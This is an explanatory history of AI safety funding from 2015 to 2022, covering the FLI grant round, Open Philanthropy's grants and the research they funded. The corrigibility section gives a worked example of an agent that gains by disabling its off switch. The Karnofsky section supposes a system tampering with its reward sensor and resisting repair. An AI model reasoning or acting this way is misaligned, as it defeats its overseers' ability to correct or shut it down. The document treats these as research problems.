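# How government and philanthropic funding for AI safety diverged, 2015 to 2022

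## The funders and the state of AI safety research in 2015

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. These systems range from aircraft autopilots to hypothetical machines more capable than any person. Between 2015 and 2022, two groups of American institutions paid for this research. Private philanthropies, mainly the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, made grants. Federal agencies, mainly the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), ran their own programmes. The two groups mostly worked apart and described their aims in different words, which raises the question of whether they divided one subject between them or began with two different ones.

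### Terms

Engineers had used some of the field's vocabulary for decades before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that the specification is the right one. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) phrases these as two questions: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" An engineer who proves that a drone's software can never command a descent below 50 metres has verified that property. The paper illustrates a failure of validation with an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The robot meets its specification, but the specification should have described the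 state of the floor instead of the amount of dirt cleaned up.

A verification result has the standard form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ." Even with a flawless proof, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ are the wrong requirements. Mathematics is little help with a mistaken ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

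*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, especially when the system is highly capable. Misalignment can be harmless in a vacuum cleaner but would be more serious in a system that controlled a company's bank accounts. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe and works correctly in its stated conditions. A manufacturer makes a case for assurance when it gives an aviation regulator its proofs, test records and hazard analyses for a flight computer. Verification supplies part of that evidence. *Robustness* means continuing to behave acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those in training, whether by chance or by attack. For example, a car's robust camera system still recognises a stop sign under snow or with stickers that a vandal chose to confuse it.

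*Explainability* is a system's ability to give reasons for its outputs that a user can understand and act on. A loan officer who learns that a short credit history led to a refusal can tell the applicant what to change. *Interpretability* means understanding what a model computes internally, and is usually for researchers. For example, a researcher might find the part of an image classifier that responds to curved edges. Many writers treat the two words as synonyms. *Fairness* is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups, and it has several competing measures. A hiring tool that shortlists equal shares of men and women satisfies one of them, but it may still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

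### How each kind of funder chooses

A foundation spends private money and answers to its donors and board. Its staff typically choose a cause, read about it, talk to people who work on it, and recommend grants on their own judgement, often without a public call for proposals. Some foundations instead hold open competitions and recruit outside reviewers to rank the proposals. Relying on staff judgement is quick and allows for field-building. This is funding meant to increase the number, skill and standing of researchers on a subject, as well as to produce results from each project. But staff-chosen grants depend on the views of a few people, and a researcher outside their circle may never learn that money was available.

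DARPA dates from 1958. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), its job is to catalyse technologies that maintain the technical superiority of the US military, and it has a culture of taking risks and tolerating failure. Its programmes centre on the programme manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins for a few years. The manager argues internally for an idea, and if the agency's leaders agree, DARPA publishes a solicitation, a public call for proposals stating what it will fund and how it will choose. The solicitation divides the work into technical areas, so one team might build an analysis tool while another supplies the vehicle to test it on. The winning teams, called performers, work under contract or agreement in phases, each with its own targets, and the manager can drop a team that misses them. A separate organisation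 commonly runs the evaluation so that performers do not evaluate their own work. Each solicitation also states whether the work counts as fundamental research, as DARPA's *Structured for innovation* explains, and the agency restricts publication where it sees a need, for example on how military systems perform.

The NSF is a civilian agency that mainly supports basic research at universities. It also publishes solicitations, but these are usually broader, and researchers propose their own problems within them. Other scientists review the proposals for intellectual merit and wider benefit to society, and an NSF programme officer recommends awards based on the reviews. Awards are usually grants, which commit the researcher to a line of enquiry but seldom to a working product. Because the reviewers come from established disciplines, a problem that most of a discipline does not yet take seriously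 is harder to get funded at the NSF than by a sympathetic foundation officer or a determined DARPA manager.

### Who was already paying

Government and philanthropic funding both began before 2015. Federal agencies coordinate their computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program. By 2005, the agencies had a budget category for "High Confidence Software and Systems", meaning software fit for aircraft, medical devices and weapons, and DARPA, the NSF, NASA and the National Security Agency all took part (NITRD, 2005). Actual spending in the category was $208.4 million in fiscal year 2014 (NITRD, 2015). The NSF spent the most, $87.2 million, and the Department of Defense, excluding DARPA, spent $56.4 million.

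DARPA's entry was only $4.5 million, which understates its interest because NITRD listed the agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) under cybersecurity. HACMS aimed to build vehicle and drone software with mathematical proofs of its security. DARPA spent $265.3 million on cybersecurity in total, including HACMS.

Some of the work came close to what people would later call AI safety. The Air Force Research Laboratory was looking for ways to certify "increasingly autonomous, flight-critical systems". For systems too complex to verify in advance, its researchers proposed monitors that would run alongside the system, predict an undesired action and prevent it. NASA was researching "assured autonomy" in aviation. But the category also included infusion pumps, air traffic control and connected highways, so only an unknown part of the $208.4 million related to AI. The NSF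 had a separate budget for AI and related subjects, $194.58 million in fiscal 2015 according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Most AI research at the time aimed to make systems more capable.

Research on the dangers of very advanced AI was tiny by comparison. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that $1.75 million was spent on it in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley spent almost all of that. MIRI worked on the mathematics of how a machine smarter than people might reason and choose. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave money to both institutes.

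The federal total of $208.4 million and the AI Impacts figure of $1.75 million measure different things, so they don't show that government was ahead by a factor of more than a hundred. NITRD counted funding by technical category, whatever the researchers' motive. AI Impacts included organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence and left out mainstream work on verification and control, because its relevance was hard to judge. A proof technique that might one day help to contain a superintelligent machine would therefore appear only in the federal total.

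### From deep learning to Puerto Rico

In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, then spread quickly through AI research. Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014.

Neural networks were awkward for people who verified software, because a network's behaviour comes out of its training data rather than from code that a programmer writes line by line against a specification. Machine learning theory does offer a probabilistic guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trained system's error will be at most ε. But Russell and colleagues point out that these bounds mostly assume conditions that real systems rarely meet, such as test cases drawn independently from the same source as the training data,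 and even then require impracticably large samples.

The same progress made advanced AI seem less remote to people who worried about it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that the step from human-level AI to far more capable systems might be fast, leaving little time for correction. He also argued that a very capable system could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one, so intelligence does not guarantee good values. Almost any goal, in his view, would give a system reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. In his best-known example, a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.

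Even sympathetic readers saw weaknesses in the argument for AI risk. In August 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell, out of which Open Philanthropy grew, published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a survey of the subject. It includes the objections that narrower systems might transform the world before any general agent exists, that a system might tamper with its own reward signal and do nothing else, and that progress past human level could be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from strong amateur play to beating everyone. GiveWell's staff still thought the risk plausible enough to prepare for. They also found that mainstream computer scientists had so far paid it little attention.

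The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others, set out to change that with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), gives the attendance as 79 and credits Tallinn with paying for the whole event. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, along with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, the law of autonomous systems, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines was science or fiction.

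The programme named no speaker or panellist from DARPA or the NSF, but some participants had federal ties. According to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Tomaso Poggio of MIT directed an NSF research centre, Bart Selman and David Parkes had held NSF career awards, and one Google employee had come from the White House science office. GiveWell, a future philanthropic funder, was represented directly by a staff member.

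After the conference the institute released an open letter, and more than 8,000 people signed it within the year. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three leading figures of deep learning, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and stated their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

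Hardly anyone could object to that, which limits what the signatures prove. GiveWell could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. Its staff reasoned that the letter strengthened the case for concern either way, since anyone who had signed without meaning to endorse that research had evidently not examined the question. But if the staff would have drawn the same conclusion whatever the signatories believed, those beliefs cannot be strong evidence for it.

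### One subject or two

The letter came with a research priorities document, a longer list of topics that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote up for *AI Magazine*. It is the most developed case from the period for treating short-term and long-term research as one subject. The short-term half covers economics, law and computer science, with the computer science divided into verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, uses the same four headings.

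For the short term, Russell and colleagues cite DARPA's work as a foundation to build on, naming HACMS and also SAFE, a project on hardware and software that resist attack. For the long term, they ask how to verify a machine that rewrites itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because there is no obvious way to use one formal system to prove that another equally strong one is reliable. They also discuss the difficulty of "aligning" (still in quotation marks) a powerful system's values with human ones, and suggest value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback so that a system can act on it. They want systems that will not resist being switched off. They justify spending on this research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely.

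The budgets of 2014 suggest that the split between philanthropies and agencies was not the division of labour their account implies, in which a funder could start at either end and work towards the middle. Federal assurance research started from a particular machine with stated operating conditions and someone who had to certify it, whereas Bostrom and MIRI started from a machine that did not exist and whose operating conditions nobody could state. The shared headings may obscure this difference, since "control" in the short-term half means handing a car back to its driver and in the long-term half means shutting down a system that has reasons to prevent it.

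If government and philanthropic funders divided one subject between them, their calls for proposals should describe related failures, their staff should know of each other's programmes, and researchers should move between those programmes without changing the problems they work on. If the funders began with two separate subjects, a researcher funded by both would probably have to write two quite different proposals. The Future of Life Institute was the first to use the shared list, in a grant competition that it opened with money from Musk within weeks of the conference.

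## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition

In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute ran the first open grant competition for AI safety. Elon Musk paid for most of it and Open Philanthropy for the rest. The institute borrowed the federal science agencies' procedure of written proposals and expert review, but told applicants it wanted projects those agencies would generally turn down.

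### From the gift to the awards

Musk's $10 million gift became public on 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). The Future of Life Institute set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants.

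The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the call for proposals, offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 to support small groups for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy. Applicants had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", including work on near-term problems whose solutions might be first steps towards long-term ones. Reviewers also rated each proposal's expected benefit per dollar. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute hoped to attract researchers new to it.

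The review had two stages. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, or somewhat longer for a centre, with a short draft budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel then invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May, of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them. Tegmark announced the results on 1 July in *And the winners are…* (2015). Nearly 300 teams had applied and 37 won, about one in eight. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 16 reviewers and $105 million in requests, of which the institute could grant only about 6%.

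The institute allowed at most 15% for overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings, administration and other shared costs. American universities usually recover much more on federal grants. A low cap leaves more money for research but makes a grant less attractive to the university that has to approve it. Open Philanthropy found that some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the cap with their institutions.

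Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start so that it could add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. Around May they concluded that $6 million was too little, and Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. It eventually gave $1,186,000. Good Ventures, one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy, dates the award to August 2015 in its record *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. The winners had been made public a month earlier.

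The extra money also solved a timing problem. Under the terms of Musk's gift, the institute had to spend $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, so every one-year project the panel chose would use part of the first year's $2 million and leave money unused in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such limit and could cover the shorter projects. Lempel also helped spread some one- and two-year budgets over a longer period.

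Open Philanthropy's funding gave it influence over the choice of winners. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Open Philanthropy reported in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that ten of them advanced, probably because of his support, and four won grants. The relationship was awkward because the institute was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on the quality of the proposals. Lempel and his colleagues found the proposals strong overall, but significantly fewer were very strong than the institute's estimate had implied.

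### "And vice versa"

In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its programme was "intended to complement, not supplement, conventional funding". It wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative, non-commercial or outside the mainstream. The institute accepted that some overlap was inevitable, but wrote that a rigorous proposal suited to its programme "will generally not be a good candidate for funding by the NSF, DARPA" or corporate laboratories, "and vice versa".

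Most of this is sensible advice for a small donor. The NSF's AI budget was so much larger that the institute's $6 million over three years would have made little difference if spent on the same projects.

"And vice versa" adds a separate claim, that proposals which suit an agency will generally not suit the institute. This does not follow from the first claim. If the institute liked 100 proposals and the NSF liked 15, with ten in common, the first claim would be true but the second would be false, because two-thirds of the NSF's favourites would also suit the institute. In reality, the agencies funded so much computer science unrelated to safety that the second claim was almost certainly true, so it is not very informative.

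The claim is more interesting, but also more doubtful, if it covers only proposals about safety. The computer science topics listed in the call were verification, validity, security and control. Federal agencies were already funding verification and security, and the research priorities document that the institute gave applicants as a guide cited DARPA's work on both. The call contrasted its aims with the "standard goal" of making AI more capable. That goal described most AI research fairly well, but not federal spending on high-confidence software.

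The institute based eligibility on whether other funders would pay for a project, not on its subject. A verification project could qualify if a government agency would find it too speculative. On this view, philanthropies and agencies shared one subject, and philanthropies funded what agencies would not. Researchers would still need to rewrite a proposal for one kind of funder before submitting it to the other, much as if there were two subjects. The rule also gave applicants a reason to emphasise the speculative side of their work, whatever they intended to do with the money.

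### Where the money went

Published totals for the round range from about $6 million to $7.1 million. The lowest figure is the original plan, which counted only Musk's money. Adding Open Philanthropy's grant gives $7,186,000, which probably explains the $7.1 million in the Future of Life Institute's annual report. The institute's July 2015 press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, rounds the awards to "about $7 million". The $11 million in its title is Musk's whole gift plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.

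The individual awards total $6,704,830, which is less than $7.1 million. The annual report lists 32 project grants worth $4,756,023, one centre grant of $1,500,000, and four conference and education grants worth $448,807. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page by the Future of Life Institute, gives $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients. The annual report's list records the amounts recommended in 2015, so its total is the best available figure for what the panel decided. The later figure may reflect what the institute eventually paid, but the institute has not published an explanation for the gap of about $205,000.

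The call also gave a rough expected split between fields, while stating that the quality of the applications would decide. Sorting the 37 awards by their titles and summaries gives this comparison:

| Field | Expected share | Awards | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 23 projects | $3,806,883 | 57% |
| Policy and forecasting | 20% | 1 centre, 4 projects | $1,793,930 | 27% |
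| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 5 projects | $655,210 | 10% |
| Education and outreach | 15% | 4 conference and education grants | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 37 awards | $6,704,830 | 100% |

Each field's actual share is its amount divided by the total. For example, computer science's share is $3,806,883 ÷ $6,704,830, or 56.8%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

Some awards could go in more than one row. Vincent Conitzer of Duke, Francesca Rossi of Padua and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $675,000 between them to build moral judgement or ethical limits into AI systems. The table lists their three projects under computer science, but the call listed "machine ethics" under law and ethics. Moving them there would cut computer science to 47% and raise law, ethics and economics to 20%. Education received less than half of its expected share either way.

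Policy exceeded its share because of a single award. Nick Bostrom's Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge, received $1.5 million, or 22% of the total. Bostrom proposed to develop policies for governments and companies long before AI exceeded human abilities, arguing that policy on earlier technologies such as nuclear fission had come too late. Some of this money was also for technical work, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The four smaller policy awards funded studies of how and when advanced AI might arrive and which safety work to do first. One of them, for $49,310, supported AI Impacts, the source of the 2014 spending estimate for this field.

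### What the researchers proposed

The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on value learning. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for a related project. Both built on *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning the system watches someone's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. If θ stands for what the person cares about, Bayes' rule gives:

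P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The last term is the system's initial belief about the person's values. Evans wanted to improve the middle term, P(actions | θ), which models how a person with those values would act. People procrastinate, act on impulse and plan badly, but existing algorithms typically assumed that they choose the best available action.

Allowing for procrastination can greatly change what a system infers about a person's goals. Suppose a system watches a student go three evenings without starting an essay. It initially gives even odds that she cares about the essay, and it assumes that she would stay idle on a given evening with probability 0.1 if she cares and 0.9 if she does not. After three idle evenings, the probability that she cares is 0.1³ ÷ (0.1³ + 0.9³), or about 0.1%, so the system would conclude that it need not help her with the essay. If the system allows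 for procrastination and assumes that even a student who cares stays idle with probability 0.8, the probability that she cares is about 41%.

The example also shows a limit of the method. A procrastinator who cares and a well-organised student who does not may behave identically, so observation cannot distinguish them without some assumption about human weaknesses. Evans planned to check his algorithms' conclusions against people's own judgements of their preferences, and to study whether a system could ever learn all human values this way.

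Russell had a similar worry, noting in his proposal that people's failure to cure cancer is no evidence that they do not care about it. His plan, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, was to turn inverse reinforcement learning into a cooperative game between a person and a machine. Only the person knows the goal, but both players are scored by the person's standard. This gives the machine a reason to watch and ask questions, and the person a reason to teach instead of just doing the task. Russell also proposed to study how the harm from a slightly wrong goal grows as the machine gets better at making decisions.

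Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to work on several problems of superintelligent systems, including *corrigibility*. A corrigible agent does not resist when its programmers try to correct it. This is hard to arrange because an agent that maximises its expected score will often have a reason to resist, even if it was never given the goal of survival. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, gets none if it is switched off, and loses 1 point for disabling the off switch. If the programmers will use the switch with probability p, the agent's expected score is 10 × (1 − p) if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. Disabling the switch therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above 0.1.

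Giving the agent points for being switched off does not fully solve the problem. If it gets more than 10 points, it has a reason to provoke its own shutdown, and if it gets far fewer, it still has a reason to resist. At exactly 10 it will leave the switch alone, but it will also have no reason to repair a broken one. Fallenstein proposed to improve small mathematical models of such agents. She compared them to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 wrote down the rocket equation and a simple model of a multistage rocket long before anyone could build one.

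The panel also funded a critic of this mathematical style, Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, who received $196,650. In his proposal he objected that proofs about self-improving machines depend on unrealistic assumptions and run into logical paradoxes, "thus not proving much at all". He wanted machines to make small, reversible changes to themselves, test them against experience, and keep only those that worked. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, by contrast, received $36,750 to program some proposed ways round the paradoxes and see how they behaved. Proofs might not apply to real machines, and testing might miss a danger that appears only once a machine is very capable, so funding both approaches was reasonable when nobody knew how such machines would work.

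Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, received $200,000 to study "unknown unknowns". He described past AI work as dealing either with problems where everything is known, such as chess, or with problems where a system can assign probabilities to a known set of possibilities. He wanted to deal with possibilities the designers had never considered. For example, an image classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must divide its probability between them, so it may label a fox a dog with 95% confidence.

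Dietterich's remedy began with anomaly detection, which measures how much a new input differs from what the system saw in training. When an input is too unusual, the system can act cautiously or ask a person for help. He also wanted systems to rule out unsafe actions before choosing the most useful of those left. One difficulty is setting the threshold for "too unusual". If it is low, the system will constantly interrupt people, and if it is high, the system will miss some of the cases that matter.

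At Carnegie Mellon, Manuela Veloso received $200,000 to work on robots that could explain their actions. She worked with small drones and with CoBots, mobile robots that carry out tasks for people in buildings. She planned to have a robot search its log of sensor readings and actions for the events that explained its behavior, then describe them in terms a person could follow. Someone who asked why a delivery was late might learn that the robot had found a corridor blocked and taken a longer route, and could then correct the robot. Such explanations are much harder to produce when a neural network has made the decision than when the robot follows a plan made of named steps.

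André Platzer, also at Carnegie Mellon and with the same sum, proposed formal verification of machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion. His tool, KeYmaera, had already helped to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but the work took considerable effort, which he wanted to reduce. A car approaching an obstacle illustrates the method. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If its controller decides once a second whether to accelerate, and can gain 2 metres per second in that time, the car could travel 21 metres before the next decision and then need another 48.4 metres to stop. At that speed, it is therefore safe to accelerate only with at least 69.4 metres of clear road, and a tool like KeYmaera can prove the general form of this rule for every speed and distance at once.

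This proof suits AI because it does not depend on how the controller makes its choices. Even a learned controller that nobody understands cannot hit the obstacle if it obeys the rule. But the proof assumes the measured distance is right, so it no longer holds if a camera fails to detect the obstacle.

A federal research programme could easily have funded Platzer's project and others like it. Nine of the 23 computer science projects aimed to verify, secure, explain or improve the reliability of systems such as cars, robots and classifiers, and their public summaries never mention a future machine as intelligent as a person. Those nine awards, which include Dietterich's and Veloso's, total $1,560,394, or 41% of the computer science money. The institute's rules allowed such work as a first step towards longer-term goals, but the awards still overlapped with government interests more than the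 "vice versa" clause suggested. Russell's and Fallenstein's proposals fit the clause much better.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy expected from the start that some winners could have found money elsewhere. It returned to the question in its April 2017 review, a year and a half into the projects. The review is the most detailed public assessment of the competition, but it was not independent. Daniel Dewey, one of the review's two main judges, had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and Future of Life Institute staff read the text before publication. The review leaves most projects unnamed to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot check its verdicts.

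The Future of Life Institute reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, figures that also appear in its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). Open Philanthropy used them as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. They can't support much more than that, because a researcher who attends a workshop has not necessarily produced anything, and some of the papers might have appeared without the grants. Grantees published another 33 papers in 2017, according to the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018).

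Dewey and Lempel were more interested in what the money had changed. They thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. They considered nine more good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the grants. They found six projects on policy and strategy less promising, and thought at least some of those would probably have gone ahead anyway. Eight projects by people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, might also have gone ahead without the grants. Two education grants looked valuable to them as well. If these groups do not overlap, eight of the 37 awards received no verdict. The reviewers had not studied the projects in depth and said their confidence was low.

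About eight of the winning projects had been below the funding bar when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Their first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable result for the projects that would have been cut first, although it is based on the researchers' own accounts.

The small size of the grants surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student. In the list of awards, the 32 project grants average $148,626, and ten fall below $100,000, the approximate minimum stated in the call. The grants were small partly because the institute, on reviewers' advice, had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. The institute also paid for multi-year projects through a series of one-year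 grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

Small grants may have kept some of the strongest researchers away. In its original account of the grant, Open Philanthropy noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the two rounds, perhaps because the modest sums did not justify a long application. It thought this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented". Judging by the project summaries, only two projects had deep learning as their main subject: Fuxin Li's study of when a network's answers are wrong and Kaj Sotala's study of how machines might learn human moral concepts. Together they received $141,642, or 2% of the total, despite the recent rise of deep learning.

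Open Philanthropy also became more worried that some proposals were about safety in name only, and that the researchers were continuing work they would have done anyway. The review gives no number of such cases. Continuing earlier work can still be useful, as with Platzer's project, which extended an existing tool to a new problem that mattered for safety. But if a researcher could have done the same work with ordinary funding, the institute's grant did not fill a funding gap. The competition's rules made this hard to detect, because "robust" and "beneficial" were broad enough to cover much existing computer science.

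Reviewers can judge a proposal's relevance, but they cannot easily tell what its author would have done without the money. A narrower topic makes it harder to relabel existing work to fit, but it also excludes people who are new to the field. The institute's second competition, in 2018, narrowed its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks rather than only a few. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applications for $47 million and awards of $2 million. The ten funded projects listed in its *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* include work on value learning, races between AI developers, and the control of superintelligent agents.

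## Open Philanthropy's AI grants, 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, got its money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began funding AI safety as a junior partner in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, contributing $1,186,000. In 2016 it made AI risk a priority and began to choose recipients itself. Over the next six years it funded a university centre, a mathematical institute, an AI laboratory, doctoral students and a think tank.

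### The 2016 case for AI as a cause

Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director, gave the reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016). He assessed causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether more work would help).

Karnofsky based his argument for the cause's importance on *transformative AI*, which he defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns only effects, so a single superintelligent agent would qualify, as would a collection of narrower systems that together transformed the economy. He thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. He was moderately confident of that figure, and highly confident only that the chance was at least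 1%.

He thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh those odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI, a 5% chance that it would then cause a global catastrophe by accident, and a research programme that could remove 1% of that danger. The last two numbers are invented, but together the three give the programme a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the programme saves 50,000 lives on average. But errors in the guesses multiply too, so if each of the three is ten times too high, the true benefit is a thousand times smaller.

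Karnofsky worried most about misuse of very powerful technologies and about accidents, in which a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal or fail to notice that its circumstances had changed. An assurance engineer would recognise these accidents as failures of validation and robustness. But Karnofsky thought the AI systems of 2016 did not pose these risks, whereas an assurance programme starts with a machine that somebody wants to certify.

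His discussion of neglectedness included only one sentence on government, which said that some government funders were interested "but they appear to operate under heavy constraints." He did not name the funders or the constraints. The claim is plausible for research on transformative AI, which hardly any agency was funding. It is less plausible for some of the technical problems on his own list, such as formally verifying AI systems and making them robust to changes in their inputs. Federal agencies had budgets for verification many times larger than what Open Philanthropy was then spending on AI.

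Karnofsky's main doubt had been tractability, since work on a technology decades away could easily be wasted. He changed his mind partly because researchers had described problems they could start on. One concerned reinforcement learning. A program that plays an Atari game learns to raise its score, but a more capable system with access to the outside world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the score, and then to avoid repair. Testing might not reveal the danger, because the system would behave this way only once it was able to. Karnofsky also argued that even if the early research came to nothing, it would increase the number of skilled people thinking about the risks.

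### Berkeley and the uncertain machine

The first large grant went to Stuart Russell. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, its staff knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. They had also been studying how philanthropists build new fields and found that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers.

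Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He had also applied to the NSF for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the NSF's decision, which was months away and would follow a very competitive review. The application is some evidence that the subjects agencies and philanthropies had in mind at least partly overlapped, although it shows only that Russell thought the NSF might be interested.

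Russell's central idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what its human wants. He had proposed to study this as a cooperative game, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, of whom Russell was one, gave the game a formal definition:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world. A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of preferences the human might have, and θ is the member of that set she actually has, which she knows and the robot does not. R gives the reward for each state and pair of actions under θ, and both players receive the same reward. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, so it includes the robot's initial belief about what she wants. γ is a number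 from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

In this game the human has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants office supplies and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she thinks only of her own output, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of nearly equal preferences will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her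 own output and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this kind of teaching because it assumes people simply do the task as well as they can. But the gain depends on the robot interpreting "one of each" correctly. The formal results describe the best the pair could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, which real people and machines may not achieve.

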